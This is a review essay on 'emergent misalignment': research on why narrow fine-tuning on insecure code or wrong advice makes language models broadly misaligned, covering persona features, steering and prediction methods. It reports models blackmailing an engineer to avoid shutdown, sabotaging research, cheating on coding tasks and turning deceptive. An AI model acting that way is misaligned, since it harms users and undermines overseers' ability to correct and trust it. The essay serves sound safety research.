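Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, says these researchers did not expect the actual result. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary, quotes this as Evans's reply to a critic who argued that anyone who deliberately trains a model to undermine human interests in one area should expect it to do so in others.

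The survey was an easy test in one respect, because the researchers only had to recognise the result as likely when they saw it on a list, not think of it themselves. But Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and a small group's surprise does not prove that nobody could have predicted the result.

The critic's argument fits the security-course control, where the model is helping the user, but it does not explain why the change was broad. "Write insecure code" fits the 6,000 examples as well as "be malicious" does, and most people would have guessed that the model would learn the narrower rule.

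### The persona explanation

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect was not specific to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

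Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers without giving it examples to copy. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned an alternative character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They therefore suggest that the training may have drawn on something already in the model.

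To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Then they *steered* the original model with each of these, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the middle layer's activity at every token. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

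The most powerful of the ten features is usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the *toxic persona* feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models largely removed the misalignment. Several of the others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

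They propose that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Making a villain more active is one way to make bad car advice more probable, so gradient descent does this, which also makes the villain's other habits more probable.

Nadaf describes a related idea, in which the training examples act as evidence about who wrote them. Some invented numbers show how this could explain the control. Suppose the odds are initially 1 to 999 that the answers come from a malicious programmer and not a careful one. A malicious programmer responds to an ordinary request with flawed code 80 per cent of the time, and a careful one 5 per cent. By Bayes's rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds by

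$$\frac{P(\text{flawed code} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{flawed code} \mid \text{careful})} = \frac{0.8}{0.05} = 16$$

After three flawed answers, the odds that the programmer is malicious are 4,096 to 999, a probability of about 80 per cent. If the user wants flawed code for a course, both programmers would supply it, so the ratio is 1 and no number of examples changes the odds. Gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes's rule, but the calculation shows how a model could learn different things from the same code, depending on why the user wanted it.

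A little further training reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated data may suppress the broad misbehaviour without removing the tendency to write insecure code. The quick reversal fits the idea that fine-tuning had only made an existing character more active, though a shallow new habit might be just as easy to remove.

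### Tests on new models and data

If the persona explanation is correct, other models should contain similar features, and the features should come from text about bad characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both in four open models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of an ordinary model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

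Nadaf's test is stronger because it identified the persona before the fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each answer twice through an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. These differences lay in much the same few directions in four unrelated fields.

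Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the unmodified model raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent. Removing them only after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

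Two of Nadaf's other results fit the explanation poorly. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the narrow field, so it may have prevented the narrow learning itself, not just its spread to other fields. And when Nadaf fine-tuned this smaller model on code, the version with the security course, a control that had removed the effect in GPT-4o, produced misaligned answers at least as often as the plain version (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2).

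Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation and make predictions without it. They ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activity in a middle layer to get a vector $\mu$. For any new prompt with activity $x$, they then calculated the distance

$$d = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\|x\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and data. Measuring this distance requires only the original model, so developers could list the prompts most likely to draw harmful answers before fine-tuning begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could be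 used to predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards.

The correlation of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and it uses the layer that gave the best result. The method also predicts only where a misbehaving model will misbehave most, not whether a new set of training data will cause misalignment.

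Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning does not simply activate a general evil persona. When they instructed four original models to act evil, distance from the training data had no consistent relation to how harmful the answers were. Changing the format of the training data, such as by recasting medical advice as code, roughly halved the effect on average. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment lowered the rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

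This is good evidence against a single villainous persona behind every case. It is weaker evidence against the explanation given by Wang and colleagues, who had already found that different training data activated different mixtures of their ten features. A persona that becomes active mainly in conversations resembling the training data would fit both sets of results. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while preserving the original model's responses in other personas, to see whether the harmful shift still occurs.

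None of these accounts reliably predicts whether the effect will appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and more strongly in larger ones. Stopping training early usually avoided the effect and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Yet Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and others in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, so there is no fixed size at which the effect begins.

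*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether including more examples of good AI systems in a model's original training text would protect it from bad fine-tuning, as the persona explanation might suggest. The models became misaligned anyway, so the explanation was a poor guide to preventing misalignment here. The test does not refute the explanation, though, because the text presumably still contained plenty of human villains.

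The toxic persona feature has been more useful as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues found that it became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although their tests still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive. The feature therefore worked on a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had not used to select it, though they could measure its activity only after fine-tuning the model.

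### Good behaviour that spreads

Training can also spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They used fictional scenarios in which a model acting on its own could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. They compared several kinds of further training:

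| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely imitated the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19 per cent.

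Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do, and much of that text is science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore expected training on documents about the constitution to help. Training on such documents and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

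The researchers correctly predicted the direction of this result, but not its size, from an idea close to the persona explanation. They acknowledge that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what the same methods will do in new settings. The fine-tuning examples alone do not determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

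Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects of harmful fine-tuning also failed to spread consistently in ten of the 12 open models, so it does not follow that bad behaviour spreads more readily than good behaviour. Researchers cannot yet predict which trained behaviours will stay narrow.

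### A new quality or an existing one

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes an existing quality dominant. Researchers could produce the misbehaviour in unmodified models by steering them, and they traced the relevant features to ordinary web text. The original GPT-4o could presumably have written a villain's lines for a novelist. What changed was that it began to talk that way to a bored user who had not asked for a villain. (Nadaf's model had already had training as an assistant, so that experiment does not show when its persona directions first formed.)

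Emergent misalignment meets the loosest definition of emergence, because nobody trained the models to behave badly in general. It fits the size-based definition less well, since it appears in some small models and is absent from many larger ones. It is not strongly emergent, and neither is any other behaviour of a network.

Broad misbehaviour after narrow training is a good example of Humphreys's conceptual emergence. Wang and colleagues point out that the natural description of the training, "producing insecure code", does not describe its broad effect. Researchers needed the term "persona" to connect the two and make sense of what they saw. The case only partly meets the standard of Krakauer and colleagues. A few directions control much of the behaviour, which is the kind of short internal description they ask for, but the best directions vary with the training data. They could also object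 that the model's original training text already contained villains.

Whether the effect is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense depends on whether anyone can derive it without carrying out the fine-tuning. Nadaf tried a short cut that uses only the first training step. Let $M$ measure how much more probable misaligned answers are than aligned ones, and let $u$ be the direction in which the first step moves the weights. For a small step of size $\epsilon$, the change in $M$ is approximately

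$$\Delta M \approx \epsilon\,\nabla M \cdot u$$

When calculated separately for each prompt, this value had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes Nadaf measured over the next 375 steps. But it mostly identified prompts whose answers were easy to shift with any training, including the harmless control. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did, so a developer could not have used the calculation to decide which of the two data sets to avoid.
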